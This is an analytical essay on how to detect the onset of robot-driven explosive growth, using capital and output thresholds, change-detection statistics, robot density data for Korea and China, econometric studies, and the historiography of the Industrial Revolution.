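Statisticians have good data on investment, but they largely have to assume the depreciation rate, δ. Canadian sales of used equipment and buildings suggest that capital loses value faster than the US accounts assume, and using the Canadian rates makes the estimated US capital stock substantially smaller. The stock's estimated growth rate changes less, because the error is much the same every year. But the error would grow if firms switched to cheaper machines that wear out sooner, as Binder expects. If new machines lost 25 per cent of their value a year while statisticians kept assuming 8 per cent, then with steady investment the official stock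 would eventually be about three times the true one.

New international rules will also change the definition of capital to include data and databases. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, estimates what this would add to the US accounts for 1997 to 2024. Because the estimates go back so far, the change need not cause a sudden jump in measured capital. But if data grew faster than machines, total capital would grow faster than under the old definition, so a threshold for robot-driven growth should cover only physical capital.

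The formula from the growth model, s·(Y/K) − δ, roughly estimates present growth. The United States invests a little over a fifth of its output, the world about a quarter and China about two fifths. If capital is worth three years of output and 5 per cent of it wears out each year, the capital stock grows by about 2 per cent a year in the United States, 3 per cent in the world and 8 per cent in China. China has invested heavily for decades, so its capital may be worth closer to four years of output, which would lower its capital growth to 5 per cent. In the mid-2020s, manufacturing output grew by roughly 3 per cent a year worldwide and 6 per cent in China, and hardly at all in the United States.

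Explosive growth would require capital to double in two years, which means growing by 41 per cent a year. By the same formula, if capital were still worth three years of output, investment would have to equal 138 per cent of output, which is impossible. Even if people consumed only half of what they produced, capital could be worth no more than about 13 months of output. Machines and buildings would therefore have to produce nearly three times as much as they do now, for example by running day and night. At today's output per machine, a construction boom of any size could not make capital grow that fast.

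Capital figures also come out late. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) updates its GDP estimates every month but publishes its stock of fixed assets only once a year. Investment is part of GDP, so quarterly investment figures are available much sooner. Investment also changes more sharply than the capital stock. If US investment doubled overnight, the capital stock's annual growth rate would rise only from 2 to about 10 per cent.

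### Thresholds on output

Most proposed thresholds are based on output. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as a rise of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. That is ten times the usual rate, since world output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, according to his *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) sets the threshold at 20 per cent.

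Both are far above what many economists expect from AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI but consider growth of more than 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4 to 5 per cent is more reasonable, and they have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They advise people to think first about how rich a country will be. Growth of 4.7 per cent a year doubles output in 15 years, and 16.6 per cent multiplies it by ten.

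| Threshold | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, world output | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Nordhaus, economic growth | 20% | 3.8 years |
| Christiano, world output | 19% | 4 years |
| Moll and Imas, US output per person | 15% | 5 years |

If Moll and Imas are right about growth, robots could do most of the work of making machines without output passing any of these thresholds.

Output thresholds can also give false alarms when applied to a single country. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022, twice Davidson's threshold, because oil companies had begun pumping from large offshore fields. Sustained growth in large economies has peaked at about 12 per cent a year, in East Asia. A threshold for world output avoids this problem because one small country's oil hardly affects the total.

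Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This test measures how abruptly growth speeds up, and it can be generalized by checking whether output doubles over any given period before it first doubles in a quarter of that time. In estimates of past world output, the only exceptions were before 3000 BC, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020).

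A reply to the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out when AI would pass the test, assuming that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is what AI produces plus what people produce. If AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, AI output rises from almost nothing to equal human output, so total output has already doubled, provided human output also grows a little. With faster AI growth, the one-year doubling comes first. If AI output grows fivefold every year, for example, total output rises by only about a third in the four years before that doubling.

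If AI output doubles every year and human output grows more slowly, total output always takes more than a year to double. The takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, even though AI output would be growing a thousandfold every decade.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in the US accounts. His "singularity" is a point after which rapid progress in computing makes the whole economy grow ever faster. In his model, this can happen if information capital, such as computers and software, can readily replace labour and other inputs. He derived five tests from the model and added a sixth for measurement errors. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker includes three of them.

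| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Nordhaus's result | Stanford lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity of substitution above one) | Ambiguous | Left out: no timely estimates |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed | Kept: no break |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed | Kept: strong evidence |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | Failed | Left out: direction unclear |
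| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Passed | Kept: mild to strong evidence |
| Industries outside computing show unexplained productivity growth | Failed | Left out: no regular data |

The two tests that the US economy passed did not suggest that a singularity was near. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reached about 80 per cent. The actual share was around 40 per cent and rising by about half a point a year. At that pace it would reach 80 per cent in about 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital.

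A straight-line projection is a poor guide to a sudden change. In the simple model with robots, capital's share reaches 67 per cent when robots do half the work. If the number of robots doubled every year, they could go from doing a twentieth of the work to doing half in little more than four years, and capital's share would rise sharply above its old trend. The tests also concentrate on computers and software, while robot-driven growth would require much more machinery. A reply under *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepts Nordhaus's results as evidence against an imminent singularity but rejects his assumption that physical capital would keep growing slowly.

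The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also disagrees with Nordhaus about the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected it to rise because information capital would accumulate. The lab thinks it might rise at first but would then fall, because each unit of capital would produce more. For physical capital, the lab is probably right about the later stage, since capital worth three years of output can't double in two years. A rise followed by a steep fall would be more informative than a rise or a fall alone, although the fall might come years after robot-driven growth began.

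### A fast sector on a small base

Even a sector that doubles every year is hard to see in total output while it is small. Suppose robot-built factories produce 0.1 per cent of world output and double their production every year. The middle column of the table shows how much they add each year as a percentage of world output at the start. The last column assumes that everything else grows by 3 per cent a year and allows for the larger total.

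| Year | Added by the robot-built sector | World growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 6 | 3.2 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 6.4 | 7.9% |
| 8 | 12.8 | 12.2% |
| 9 | 25.6 | 19.3% |
| 10 | 51.2 | 30.4% |

Outside major crises, world growth usually stays within about one percentage point of its average. If a typical deviation is one point, growth more than two points above average, or over 5 per cent, is unusual. Growth first passes that level in year 6, but economists would not see it until early in year 7, when the first estimates for year 6 come out and the sector already makes 5 per cent of world output. They might still put it down to luck. World output grew by about 6 per cent in 2021 because it was recovering from the pandemic.

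Growth reaches 30 per cent, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, in year 10, so someone who acted on the first unusual figure would have only about three years' warning. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the general point that AI might have little effect on the economy until just before transforming it.

If the sector starts at 0.01 per cent of world output, detection comes about three years later. Using manufacturing output instead of total output brings detection forward by about a year. Manufacturing is roughly a sixth of the world economy, so the sector's proportional effect on it is about six times as large, but manufacturing output also varies more. If it varies three times as much, the sector becomes detectable in year 5.

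Falling prices could delay detection for much longer. GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it. If the price of the robot-built factories' output falls by 30 per cent a year, the value of their sales grows by only 40 per cent a year even though the quantity doubles. The factories would then not add two points to growth until about year 10. Nordhaus found a mild effect of this kind in US consumer spending since 1929, where products whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share. Moll and Imas argue that explosive growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever machines can make.

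Economists who wait for output to double would take even longer to recognise a gradual acceleration. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines that US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer might not accept that a new kind of growth had begun until after the second doubling, 22 years after the start.

### Tests for a change in the trend

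Statisticians have tests that look for a change in a series without waiting for one extreme figure. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up small surprises. It starts at zero. Each year the statistician takes growth, subtracts the normal rate and a small allowance for luck, and adds the result to the running sum. If the sum falls below zero, it goes back to zero. In symbols,

S(t) = max[0, S(t−1) + g(t) − m − k]

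where g(t) is growth in year t, m is the normal rate and k is the allowance. The alarm goes off when S passes a chosen level, h. One good year in isolation rarely sets it off, but several in a row can.

With a normal rate of 3 per cent and an allowance of half a point, the robot-built sector leaves the sum at zero for three years, then raises it to 0.2, 1.1, 3.2 and 7.6 in years 4 to 7. The next table shows the effect of different alarm levels, assuming that ordinary growth varies by one point around its average and that each year is independent of the last.

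| Alarm level, h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if growth rises by one point and stays there | Alarm in the robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 years | 4 years | Year 6 |
| 3 | 120 years | 6 years | Year 6 |
| 4 | 340 years | 8 years | Year 7 |
| 5 | 940 years | 10 years | Year 7 |

Raising the alarm level from 2 to 5 makes false alarms more than 20 times rarer, but it adds about six years to the delay in detecting a modest, lasting rise in growth. For a sector that doubles every year, it adds only one year. A cautious test is therefore practical for detecting an industrial explosion, but too slow for detecting robot-driven growth that starts gradually.

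False alarms would be more frequent than the table suggests, because real economies go through crises and recoveries. The rebound of 2021 would have set off an alarm at level 2, though not at level 3. A test could avoid this by measuring output against its level before the crisis, since a recovery only restores lost output.

### How long economists took to notice past breaks

Trend growth in US output per hour of work has changed at least twice since the Second World War. Growth averaged close to 3 per cent a year from 1948 to 1973, fell to 1.5 per cent, and returned to about 3 per cent from 1996. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, November 2006) examines how long it took to recognise these breaks.

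Economists took many years to recognise the productivity slowdown that began in 1973. Policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow and kept interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation. The slowdown was hard to see because quarterly productivity figures are extremely erratic. In 43 per cent of the quarters since 1947, productivity had either fallen or grown at an annual rate of more than 5 per cent.

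Economists also argued for years about the speed-up of the 1990s. In September 1999, a paper for the Shadow Open Market Committee, a group of economists who comment on US monetary policy, gave reasons to doubt that the gains would last, one being that few sectors shared in them. In 2000 the economist Robert Gordon attributed about half of the acceleration to the business cycle. Research showing that the gains had spread beyond the computer industry was not published until 2002.

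Kahn and Rich tested whether a better method would have found the break sooner. Their model assumes that the economy is always in a state of either fast or slow growth and calculates the probability of each. It uses productivity, along with real hourly pay and consumption per hour of work, which should follow the same long-run trend. They ran it on the data available in August of each year from 1993. The probability of fast growth showed no change with the 1997 data, rose clearly with the 1998 data, and was close to 100% with the 1999 data. The model would therefore have detected the break within two years.

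That estimate used productivity, pay and consumption together. In a more technical paper, Kahn and Rich conclude that productivity figures alone are not enough to identify such a break. The estimated delay also depends on when the estimate is made. In a 2003 conference version, they had put it at one quarter.

Revised data can also change the result. Pay grew slowly in 2005, and the model began to indicate a possible return to slow growth. Statisticians then revised the pay figures upward and the signal disappeared, so in 2006 Kahn and Rich concluded that the trend was still strong. But by 2013 their own estimates showed that the economy had almost certainly entered the slow state by early 2005. The original signal was probably right, and the revision had hidden it for a time.

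This model might fail if robots took over much of the work. It relies on pay rising in step with productivity, but robot-driven growth could raise output faster than pay because more of the income would go to the owners of machines. Slow pay growth could then make the model show a productivity slowdown during a boom. Slow consumption growth could cause the same error if people invested a larger share of output.

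Economists are now having a similar dispute about US productivity growth in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimated it at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the past decade. He told Fortune (2026) that the benefits of AI were starting to appear, but that several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm this. The Economist put the figure at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average, in an article that The Nightly republished as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

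The recent rise in productivity also looks unlike the one in the 1990s. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* says output grew by about 5 per cent a year then, whereas the present rise resembles 2009, when productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the pickup probably comes from causes older than generative AI.

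A break caused by robots would be easier to find than the breaks of 1973 and the 1990s if it kept growing. Those moved the trend by about one and a half points and then stopped. The robot-built sector in the example adds that much in year 5 and more than twice as much in year 7.

### A surge of capital without robots

Spending on data centres shows how investment could boom while people still did the work. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that US firms are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them. Total business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that data-centre investment will average 3.6 per cent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, which would make it larger relative to the economy than the American booms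 in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications.

The boom in data-centre spending has hardly raised US output so far. Furman simulated it with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy and found that GDP in the third quarter of 2026 was only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. Data-centre spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which add nothing to US GDP. The 0.3 per cent estimate covers only the effect of the spending, not any productivity gains from AI itself.

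A year earlier, Furman's figures had given a very different impression. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported Furman's calculation that US output would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1 per cent in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. Furman only subtracted that investment from the growth figures, while the simulation also allows for imports and for the higher interest rates that hold back other investment when data centres boom. A rule for dating the onset should therefore not use a sector's "contribution to growth" without checking whether the equipment was imported.

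A threshold on total investment would give a false alarm here, but the rest of the accounts do not look like robot-driven growth. Private investment outside data centres and their equipment fell from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent. Robot-driven growth would need many more factories, but spending on factory construction fell by 22 per cent in a year. The boom also lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points, so it drew in human workers.

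Prices are another check. Carollo and colleagues report that memory chips and other data-centre supplies have become more expensive, as usually happens when demand exceeds capacity. If robots could cheaply expand the whole supply chain, production equipment should get cheaper even as its sales rose rapidly. Shortages could still occur early on, so rising prices would not rule out robot-driven growth.

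### Electricity and metals as faster signs

Factories need electricity and metal whatever they make, and countries publish physical quantities for both every month. Analysts do not have to adjust these figures for prices or estimate how fast machines wear out. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that US electricity generation was growing slightly faster, which it classed as mild evidence of transformation, but it found nothing unusual in total energy use.

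Total electricity use is a flawed measure of robot-driven industrial growth because data centres use so much of it. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Running at full power all year, that capacity would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours, more than a third of current American generation. Industrial electricity use excluding data centres would be a better measure, but it might still react late, because utilities lag years behind machinery and metals in Binder's calculations.

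Metals should therefore respond sooner. Roughly a sixth of the world's steel goes into machinery, so if machinery output doubled in a year and nothing else changed, steel use would rise by about 17 per cent, compared with an ordinary change of 3 per cent. But buildings and infrastructure take about half of all steel, so a fall in construction could hide a smaller rise in machinery. Deliveries of steel to machine makers would be more informative than total steel use.

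Even a very steep rise in metal output would not show whether robots or people were doing the work. China's steel output nearly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, doubling about every three and a half years, while people built and ran the steelworks.

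## Country comparisons: why many robots have not brought explosive growth

If today's robots could set off fast industrial growth, that growth should appear first in the countries that use them most. The usual measure of robot use is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 people employed in manufacturing. The IFR published the 2024 figures in April 2026.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 workers | Workers per robot |
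|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 8 |
| Singapore | 818 | 12 |
| Germany | 449 | 22 |
| Japan | 446 | 22 |
| United States | 307 | 33 |
| China | 166 | 60 |
| World | 132 | 76 |

None of these countries has had anything like explosive growth. Germany, third in the table, manufactures less than it did in 2018.

### South Korea and China

South Korean manufacturing output has grown by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year since 2019. The number of factory workers has hardly changed, so output per worker has grown at about the same rate. Economy-wide growth has been slowing for thirty years, and in *From Miracle to Mediocrity?* Kang and Park examine causes such as ageing, shorter working hours and the end of productivity catch-up. Growth might have been even lower without robots, but the world's highest robot density has not stopped the slowdown.

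Annual robot installations in Korea have also stopped growing. They have stayed near 31,000 since 2019, with 30,600 in 2024, according to an IFR release carried by Presseportal, and 30,000 in 2025. The IFR thinks new car plants could raise installations in 2027. If robots last 12 years, as the IFR assumes, installing 31,000 a year can sustain a stock of at most 372,000.

China has a lower density but far more robots. The IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that the country had 2,027,000 at the end of 2024, after the stock had doubled within three years. A rule that dated the onset of robot-driven growth to the first three-year doubling of the robot stock in a large country would therefore have given a false alarm, since Chinese manufacturing output was growing by about 6 per cent a year. Output per worker probably grew about as fast, because the number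 of factory workers changed little.

Annual installations rose only 10 per cent over those three years. *Industrial robot installations* (Wübbeke, 2026) gives 268,000 for 2021, around 290,000 for 2022, slightly fewer for 2023 and 295,000 for 2024. The stock of robots doubled because few old ones were removed from the count.

The same figures cast doubt on the doubling itself. Chinese factories installed at most 875,000 robots from 2022 to 2024, so the stock must have been at least 1.15 million at the end of 2021 and grown by no more than 76 per cent over the next three years. The IFR seems to have measured from the moment in 2021 when the stock passed one million. A rule based on year-end figures would not have been met in 2024, although it would have been in the late 2010s, when the stock was smaller and growing faster. Even in 2025, when installations jumped to 354,000, the stock grew by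 at most 17 per cent, and at that rate it would take more than four years to double.

### How China fell from third place to 22nd

Before April 2026, the IFR ranked China far higher. Its *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put China's robot density at 470 for 2023, third in the world and ahead of Germany and Japan.

Amelia Michael, in *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, found the mistake by working backwards. The IFR does not publish its count of workers, but anyone can recover it:

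workers = robots / density × 10,000

Dividing the number of robots by robot density gives 12.9 million manufacturing workers for the United States, which matches official figures. For China, 1.76 million robots and a density of 470 per 10,000 workers give about 37 million, which is much too low. The 2023 census found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed people. Michael traced the low number to a category in the Chinese yearbook called "urban non-private units", which has 35.8 million manufacturing employees. The category dates from the planned economy and leaves out private and rural companies.

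| Who counts as a manufacturing worker | Number | China's density in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The IFR's original count | 37 million | 470 |
| All employees | 105 million | 167 |
| Employees and self-employed | 123 million | 143 |

In April 2026 the IFR adopted newer data from China's statistics bureau and published a density of 166 for 2024. This nearly matches Michael's 167, partly by luck, because the two figures are for different years. The IFR says density rose 17 per cent from 2023, so its revised figure for that year must be about 142. The IFR therefore seems to count the self-employed as well.

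The revision also lowered the averages. The IFR had reported a world density of 162 for 2023 and now reports 132 for 2024. Its 2024 headline claim that world density had doubled in seven years, from 74 to 162, needs to be recalculated.

South Korea's density, by contrast, rose 21 per cent, from 1,012 for 2023 to 1,220 for 2024. About 31,000 new robots could have raised a stock of about 370,000 by at most about 8 per cent, even if no old ones had been retired. The rest of the increase must come from a lower count of workers. Korean factories did not lose a tenth of their staff in a year, so the IFR may have changed its source of employment data for South Korea too.

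A rule that dated the onset to a robot density of 400 would have put China's onset in 2022, when the IFR's figure was 402, but the 2026 revision would have reversed that result. Growth in density was more reliable than its level, because a proportional error does not affect a growth rate. The old series rose 17 per cent in 2023, and the new one rose 17 per cent in 2024. But the error may not stay proportional. If workers had moved from state firms to private ones, the old measure would have risen without any new robots. Density also doubles if half the workers leave and the number of robots stays the same. A threshold should therefore apply to the number of robots, with the number of workers published separately under a fixed definition.

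### Why so many robots have had so little effect

Robots have not brought explosive growth partly because the world spends very little on them. The IFR values a record year of installations at $16.7 billion, or about 0.06 per cent of the roughly $28 trillion the world invests each year. Buyers also pay for grippers, safety fences, programming and installation. If these triple the cost, the total is about $50 billion, still under 0.2 per cent of investment.

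On the same assumption, the world's 5 million robots cost about $465 billion. If they earn 20 per cent of that each year, they produce less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Even doubling the number of robots within a year would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth.

South Korea's experience suggests that many robots are worth little more than they cost. If they were worth far more, firms should be rushing to buy them. In 2018 South Korea cut its tax credit for automation by large firms from 7 to 3 per cent. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, reports that Korean industries then reduced installations by 28 per cent compared with their Japanese counterparts. Some of that gap may have had other causes, but if a change of four percentage points in cost made anything like that difference, many robots must have been close to breaking even. The tax change could explain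 why installations fell, but not why they then stayed flat for six years.

Robots also do too little of the work to bring explosive growth. The table shows what share of the work they do in South Korea if each robot counts as one, two or three workers.

| Workers one robot equals | Share of factory work robots do at 1,220 | Density at which they do half | Years to get there at 7% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
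| 1 | 11% | 10,000 | 31 |
| 2 | 20% | 5,000 | 21 |
| 3 | 27% | 3,333 | 15 |

The last column uses the average growth of Korean robot density since 2019. If installations stay flat, density cannot keep growing at that rate unless the workforce shrinks. In the row with the most generous assumptions, robots add 37 per cent to the country's factory labour. With an exponent of two thirds on labour, as in the earlier example, that raises output by 23 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent a year over the three decades in which Korea built up its robots.

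The table is also based on the assumption that a robot can take over whichever task comes next. *Do robots boost productivity?* (Schneider, 2025), a review of 85 studies, cites research showing that robots are concentrated in a few uses, mainly handling parts and loading machines. Once a factory has robots for the tasks that suit them, another robot may add nothing.

Another explanation is that robots replace missing workers instead of adding to the workforce. The IFR expects labour shortages to help Chinese demand for robots grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). If each of the 354,000 robots installed in 2025 does the work of two people, together they replace about 700,000 workers, or 0.6 per cent of China's manufacturing workforce. A decline in that workforce of 1 per cent a year would more than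 offset this addition.

This could matter a great deal in the future, but it explains little so far because neither country's factory workforce has shrunk much. The evidence on ageing is also mixed. *How demography shapes the macroeconomic returns to automation*, by Kuncz, Németh and Szabó-Bakos, presents a model of five countries, including South Korea, that reproduces a link between ageing and robot accumulation. But *Aging, automation, and productivity in Korea*, by Park, Shin and Kikkawa (2021), found no evidence that Korean industries with older workers adopted more robots.

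Most robots also go to a few industries. Half of China's installations in 2025 were in electronics and car manufacturing. The table combines the IFR's figures for 2024 with those in Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026).

| Chinese industry | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 83,000 | 96,400 | +16% |
| Cars | 57,200 | 78,900 | +38% |
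| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 78,700 | +44% |
| Food and drink | 8,900 | about 5,600 | −37% |
| Textiles, leather and clothing | 5,700 | about 460 | −92% |

If robots raised productivity by 10 per cent in industries that make up a fifth of manufacturing, manufacturing as a whole would gain 2 per cent. In a country where manufacturing is a quarter of the economy, that would mean a one-time rise of half a per cent in national output. Robots are unevenly spread within industries too. Jeong and Jo's *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* finds that Korean adoption is concentrated in large electronics and car firms. A study cited by Schneider found that only 8 per cent of German manufacturing plants used robots in 2018.

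The metal and machinery row matters most for telling when robot-driven growth begins, because this group includes firms that make production equipment. Its installations almost doubled in two years, rising 31 per cent in 2024 and 44 per cent in 2025. But the group also includes makers of ordinary metal goods, and figures for single industries can reverse quickly. Food makers, for example, raised their installations by 86 per cent in 2024, then cut them by more than a third.

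Finally, people still build the robots and the factories. If labour is half the cost of a robot, as Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate for physical capital in general, the $16.7 billion would pay about 210,000 workers $40,000 each. That is about 770 hours of human work for each of the 542,000 robots installed in 2024, and more if wages are lower. The IFR's world density implies about 350 million manufacturing workers, so robot makers could double their output several times before running short of people. Ten doublings without any saving of labour would require more than 200 million workers. The need for human workers would therefore stop a long explosion, but it cannot explain why Korean installations are flat today. Weak demand for the robots now available is a better explanation.

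### What econometric studies have found

The best-known attempt to measure the effect directly is *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018). It compared industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007 to see whether productivity grew faster where firms added more robots per hour worked. The data covered 14 industries, and the countries included South Korea, according to Graetz and Michaels's earlier summary, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (2015).

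A simple comparison could mislead, because industries that are already productive pay higher wages, which gives them more reason to buy robots. Graetz and Michaels therefore also used a measure that predates most robots, the share of an industry's hours in 1980 that went into occupations robots could later replace. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, so that by the end of the period productivity was about 5 per cent higher than it would have been without them.

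That estimate is surprisingly large for a technology on which firms spend so little. In the cost calculation above, a stock of robots growing by 9 per cent a year would add only about 0.05 points, even within manufacturing. Either robots earned several times what they cost, or the estimate also includes the effect of other modernisation in the same industries. Schneider describes a replication by Bekhtiar and colleagues that supports the second explanation. When they limited the analysis to manufacturing and mining, where robots are common, the effect on productivity was half as large.

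The effect also seems to have weakened over time. Almeida and Sequeira (2023), in another paper called *Robots at work*, applied much the same method to 25 countries, all European except the United States. They ranked industries by how much their robot density had risen. They estimated the effect on productivity growth at 5.6 to 8.4 percentage points for 1997–2007 and 1.3 to 2.8 for 2008–17, a fall of two thirds or more. The later period includes the financial crisis and its aftermath, which may explain part of the fall.

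Schneider's review pools 1,849 estimates of the relationship between robots and productivity. He converted each one into a partial correlation, which measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how closely the two move together when other factors are held constant. By a common convention, anything below 0.07 is too weak to count even as small. The simple average was 0.09, but it fell to 0.01 when he gave more weight to the more precise estimates.

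That gap suggests that weak or negative results often go unpublished. In one of Schneider's models, a clearly positive result was almost 20 times as likely to be published as a clearly negative one. Schneider works for VDMA, the German engineering association that also houses the IFR's office. VDMA would presumably prefer a larger effect, which makes the finding more credible. But a partial correlation does not show how many percentage points robots add to growth, and a real but modest gain could be hard to detect among everything else that changes productivity.

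The results for South Korea are weaker still. Park and colleagues found in industry-level data that robots did not directly raise productivity growth, although they reduced the harm from an ageing workforce. Park and Shin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, used a government survey of companies with at least 50 regular employees, which covered 13,824 firms in 2022, and matched each firm that adopted robots with similar firms that had none. Robot adopters hired more people but did not become more productive, while firms that adopted AI did become more productive.

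The survey records only whether a firm uses robots, not how many it has. Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* reports on another Korean study, published by the Bank of Korea's research institute, which found that firms that had adopted robots employed about 2 per cent fewer people than other firms. The two studies differ on whether jobs rise or fall, but neither describes factories that expand without people.

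Studies of China are more favourable. Schneider lists several that found that robots raised productivity, and one that found that productivity fell at first and rose later. In an earlier version of his review, he noted that China dominates the single-country estimates for developing and emerging economies. But the estimates for these economies were less than 0.01 higher on his scale, so Chinese factories do not seem to be a large exception.

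### "Not yet" or "never"

People who expect an industrial explosion can reply that none of this evidence counts against them. If the remaining human tasks limit output, as in the bottleneck argument, most of the gain from automation comes after machines have taken over most tasks. Raising the machines' share of tasks from 10 to 20 per cent raises maximum output by an eighth, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent doubles it. Korean robots probably do between a tenth and a quarter of factory work, and other countries' robots do less, so researchers cannot learn what happens at 90 per cent from regressions on these countries.

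The reply is sound, but the record would look the same if the process were never going to start. Researchers need measurements that would differ between the two cases.

If there is a threshold beyond which automation brings explosive growth, the gain from each further step of automation should eventually grow. Schneider finds signs that these gains have been shrinking, as do Almeida and Sequeira, which is evidence against a threshold within reach of ordinary programmed robots. The findings are much weaker evidence about robots that can learn new tasks, because hardly any were at work in the years these studies cover.

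Another test is how factories use robots when prices fall. If robots became much cheaper and Korean factories bought more of them only for welding and loading, installations would rise for a few years and then level off again. That would suggest that robots' abilities, rather than their cost, limit their use. If the same factories began to use robots for wiring, repairs and setting up new lines, robots would be taking over more of the tasks that people do, even if this had no visible effect on total output yet.

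China's machinery makers are the best place to test for fast growth without extra human hours, because they are adding robots quickly and make equipment that other factories need. If they and their suppliers passed this test, that would favour the "not yet" explanation.

Years without any of these signs can't prove that no threshold lies ahead, however many pass, but they should count as some evidence. Suppose that if there is a threshold ahead, there is a one-in-ten chance each year that a sign appears, and that if there isn't, no sign ever appears. Ten years without a sign would then roughly triple the odds that there is no threshold ahead.

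South Korea already collects some of the data needed to tell when robot-driven growth has begun. Its annual survey tracks robot and AI use at the same firms, and so far Park and Shin have found no evidence that firms using both have become more productive. A productivity gain among those firms could appear in the survey years before it affected national figures, especially if the survey also recorded how many robots each firm has and what they do.

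## Economic history: how the start of the Industrial Revolution was dated

The Industrial Revolution is the best-studied case of a lasting rise in the rate of industrial growth. It happened first in Britain, and economists still disagree about when it began. Their dates range from about 1600 to the 1820s, depending on what they measure.

In *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr traces the popularity of the term "Industrial Revolution" to lectures by the Oxford historian Arnold Toynbee, published in 1884. Toynbee thought the essence of the change was that competition replaced medieval rules on production and trade. Other historians have defined the revolution by the rise of factories, by new technology or by faster growth of national income. The usual dates, 1760 to 1830, come from a 1948 book by the historian T. S. Ashton. Mokyr doubts that any test could settle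 the matter, because national income grew gradually while patents and cotton output grew much faster.

The date soon mattered in politics. According to *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution*, the case for free trade in early twentieth-century Britain relied on the claim that growth had been slow before 1760.

### How a sharp rise became a gradual one

In a 1962 book, the economists Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole made the first full attempt to measure the national economy of the period. Wrigley (2003) recounts in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* that they found a "crucial change" after 1785, when output per person began to rise at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the eighteenth century.

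Twenty years later, Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, estimated that industry had grown about a third more slowly than this in the decades around 1800. Historians had not changed their view of how large the economy was in the mid-nineteenth century, so Harley concluded from the slower growth that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as they had assumed.

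Nicholas Crafts reached similar results for the whole economy in a 1985 book. Wrigley reports his estimates that output per person grew by 0.31 per cent a year from 1700 to 1760, 0.35 per cent from 1780 to 1801 and 0.52 per cent from 1801 to 1831. On these figures, growth barely sped up around 1785, which had been taken as the date of the crucial change. Output per person rose by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1831, compared with 87 per cent on Deane and Cole's figures.

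Most of the dispute about industry was over cotton. An index of industrial output should weight each industry by its share of the total. The economist Walther Hoffmann, who published a widely used index in 1955, had no figures for many industries and assumed they had grown at the average rate of the others. This assumption doubled the weights of cotton and iron from about 6 to 12 per cent each. Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew about 23-fold, while most industries grew by 40 to 200 per cent. Deane and Cole gave too much weight to overseas trade, which wars and growing colonies had boosted, and used an unsuitable price index to adjust for inflation.

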